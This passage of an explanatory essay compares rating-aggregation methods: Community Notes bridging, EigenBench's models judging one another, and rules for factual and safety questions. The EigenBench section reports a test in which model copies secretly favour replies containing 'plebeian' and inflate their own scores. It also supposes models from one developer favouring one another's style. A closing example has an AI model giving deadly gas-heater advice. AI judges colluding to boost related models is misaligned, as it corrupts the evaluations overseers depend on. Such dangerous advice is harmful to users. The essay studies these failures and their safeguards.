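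Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the formula:

Predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the overall mean, or how readily people rate notes as helpful in general.
- iᵤ is the leniency of contributor u.
- iₙ is the helpfulness of note n beyond what leniency and viewpoint explain. This is the bridging score.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoint factors of the contributor and the note. Their product is positive when both have the same sign, and raises the predicted rating. It is negative when the signs differ.

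The software estimates the factors from the ratings alone, without any labels for which contributors are on the left or the right. It starts with rough values for all the terms, compares the predicted ratings with the real ones, and adjusts the values to reduce the squared errors. If two people repeatedly approve of the same notes and reject the same others, giving their factors the same sign improves the predictions for both. In the tenancy case, evaluators who liked X and similar replies would get factors with the same sign, and most of them would be tenants.

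Suppose tenants have a factor of +1, landlords have a factor of −1, everyone is equally lenient, and μ is 4.5. X then has a factor of 2 and a bridging score of −0.5, since 4.5 − 0.5 + 2 = 6 for tenants and 4.5 − 0.5 − 2 = 2 for landlords. Y has a factor of 0 and a bridging score of +0.5.

This result depends on putting zero halfway between the groups. If the software put zero at the panel's average viewpoint, tenants would be at +0.4 and landlords at −1.6. The same ratings would then give X a bridging score of +0.7, and X would win, as it does with a plain average. Both versions fit the ratings equally well, so the software needs a further rule to choose between them. Community Notes penalises large values, and in its 2022 version the penalties on μ and the two i terms were five times as heavy as those on the viewpoint factors. This makes the software explain ratings by viewpoint where it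 can, but does not guarantee that zero falls halfway between groups of unequal size. If the organiser already knows who rents and who lets, giving the two groups equal weight is simpler and more predictable.

### Evidence from Community Notes

In December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter surveyed 7,387 of its users. People who saw notes selected by the bridging method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes selected by a simple supermajority rule, which required at least 84% of contributors to have called a note helpful. Republicans found the bridging notes about ten percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, while Democrats found them three points more helpful.

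The team used this survey to choose between algorithms, so the 41% reduction probably overstates the effect of the one they chose. In a later survey of 15,935 people the reduction was 26%, although that survey included notes that had scored too low for publication. In a separate experiment on the platform, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or share the posts.

A more recent analysis suggests that one viewpoint factor is too few. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted the formula to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes. In a separate test on newer data, the typical error in predicting ratings not used to fit the model was 0.377 with no viewpoint factors, 0.309 with one and 0.290 with two. A third barely reduced it, to 0.289. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first factor as left against right and the second as trust in institutions such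 as health agencies.

They then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided people politically. The platform had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second factor, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. The notes that caused the most disagreement still got low bridging scores when two factors were fitted, so some of them may have been less helpful. But with one factor, the software cannot record that people at one end of the second factor liked them. Tenants and landlords may likewise differ in how much they trust courts, and a single factor could mix up this difference with their differing interests.

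Bridging also leaves many questions without a published answer. The platform published 10.85% of the notes in this dataset, ranging from 27.2% of those on scams and fraud to 6.3% of those on Israel and Gaza. Some of the unpublished notes were poor, and others had too few ratings.

Rewarding people for agreeing with the final result can damage their ratings. In September 2022, Community Notes introduced a score that rises when a contributor's rating matches a note's eventual label, and new contributors needed a good score to write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of contributors on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 contributors active before and after the change, the correlation between sharing a note's viewpoint and rating it helpful dropped from 0.79 to 0.53.

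Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that contributors adapted their ratings to the expected result, though other changes to Twitter after Elon Musk took over in October 2022 may also have contributed. Paying landlords more for matching the panel's final score would still give them a clear incentive to do the same, so the organiser should not do it. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to people whose ratings are stable once the formula has allowed for their usual leanings, which improved predictions in their data. But stability is not a measure of fairness, because a landlord who gives every tenant-friendly reply a 2 is also stable.

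### Models that judge one another

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) combines judgements from AI models and uses those same judgements to set how much each model's opinion counts. Two models answer the same request without being told the judging criteria. A third model, which is not told who wrote the answers, decides which one better fits a constitution, a written list of criteria for a trait such as kindness. It compares the answers in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as a tie, as in Soumik's combined method.

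From these verdicts, the software estimates how much each model i trusts each model j. Each model's trust adds up to 1 across all the models, including itself. The score of model j is then

tⱼ = sum over all models i of (tᵢ × trust of i in j)

Chang and colleagues assume that models whose answers fit the constitution better are also better at judging other models' answers, so they use each model's score as its weight as a judge. The software starts with equal weights and recalculates them until they stop changing. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may hold for kindness but not for every trait, since a model that speaks plainly may be no better than others at recognising plain speech.

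The weighting can also magnify favouritism. Suppose that A and B each give a third model, C, a tenth of their trust, while C gives itself nine-tenths. C's score c satisfies c = 0.1 × (1 − c) + 0.9 × c, so c is 0.5, whereas equal weights would give 0.37. If C gave itself only half its trust, the weighting would instead lower its score to 0.17, from 0.23 with equal weights.

Chang and colleagues tested what happens when several models favour one another. They began with GPT-4.1 Mini playing three ordinary characters, then added up to five copies instructed to use the word "plebeian" in their replies and to prefer replies containing it. The copies' scores rose rapidly as their number grew. They report that the original characters' scores were relatively unaffected, even when the copies were in the majority. But they had fixed the average score of the three originals, so the results could show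 how those three changed relative to one another, but not whether all three had lost ground to the copies. The copies sometimes disobeyed their instructions, and Chang and colleagues expect that more obedient ones would take over the ranking once they were a majority.

Models can also raise one another's scores without a secret word, for example if five models from one developer share a style and prefer it. Chang and colleagues describe one safeguard, which is to reserve part of the weight for human judges. If people get 20% of the weight and also give C a tenth of their trust, C's score falls from 0.5 to 0.28.

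A further test with human judges supports the method, with limits. Seven people, including some members of the research team, judged the same kind of comparisons as the models. The average distance between a person's verdicts and a model's was 0.313, the same as the published average between people. But the published average includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Without those zeros, the average distance between people is 0.366, so models were closer to people than people were to one another. The models may have been reproducing a middle opinion that few individuals held.

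In the other test, 15 models judged one another's answers to difficult science questions without seeing the correct answers. The resulting ranking was close to the ranking by accuracy, with a Kendall correlation of 0.77 (1 would be a perfect match). Science questions have right answers on which competent models can converge, so this result gives less reason to trust a consensus about kindness, where models may agree because their developers trained them similarly.

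### When the unpopular reply is correct

The main objection to bridging and equal weights is that a reply can be acceptable to both sides and still be wrong. If tenants do not legally have to pay for ordinary wear, reply X is right. Landlords may have given it a 2 because it costs them money, and both rules would then reward Y for advising the tenant to pay what she does not owe.

Evidence from Community Notes gives this objection some support. *Community-Based Fact-Checking on Twitter's Birdwatch Platform* (2021) examined the reasons people gave for calling notes unhelpful. "Incorrect" made up only 10% of these reasons, compared with 19% each for missing or unreliable sources and for speculation or bias. Wojcik and colleagues' surveys do not settle the question either, because they measured whether notes made people less likely to agree with a post, which a persuasive false note could also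 do.

Agreement can still be useful evidence when nobody can check the answer directly. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2021 study by Allen and colleagues in which a small, politically balanced crowd matched professional fact-checkers on contested news. People with opposed interests are unlikely to make the same error for selfish reasons, but they can make it for other reasons. For example, the eight evaluators who distrusted newcomers would give B's advice about six months' rent a very high bridging score, so the organiser still needs Sen's open impartiality.

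### Choosing a rule for the question

For questions of fact, the organiser should check the answer rather than rely on the panel's average. For example, she can ask a housing lawyer whether the tenant owes anything. If the tenant owes nothing and Y says that he or she must pay half, Y fails on accuracy, however many people like it. If nobody can establish the answer, the organiser can reasonably fall back on a balanced panel's verdict, but she should publish it as an opinion.

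Suppose instead that Y correctly says the tenant owes nothing, but suggests that paying half would avoid months of argument. Both replies are now accurate, and the two groups disagree only about how much it matters to avoid a dispute with the landlord. The organiser should report tenants' and landlords' scores separately. If she must choose one reply for both groups, equal weight is a sensible default because neither group can then outvote the other just by having more members. She could defend a jury with more tenants if they have more to lose, as long as she discloses the imbalance and the reason for it. Bridging makes more sense for a public website with thousands of voters, where she does not know what divides them and each person has rated many replies.

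Averaging is least suitable for judgements of safety. Experts called 30% of the DICES conversations unsafe when the majority of evaluators called them safe, and the reverse happened in only 4%. The experts also wrote the rating guidelines, so part of the gap may reflect company policy rather than dangers that the others missed. Even so, a majority can call a conversation safe when others have serious concerns about it.

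Suppose an AI model tells a tenant with no other heating to block a draughty vent beside a gas heater. Most of the panel find the advice practical, but three people who have used such heaters warn that the fumes could kill her. The organiser should send the reply to a gas engineer, whatever its average score.

She cannot do this for every isolated complaint. If each of 36 evaluators independently flags 5% of safe replies by mistake, about 84% of safe replies will get at least one flag. Requiring four flags reduces this to about 10%, but would have missed the gas heater. A better rule is to send a reply for checking when even one evaluator describes a specific, serious harm, and to require several flags when evaluators say only that it seems unsafe.
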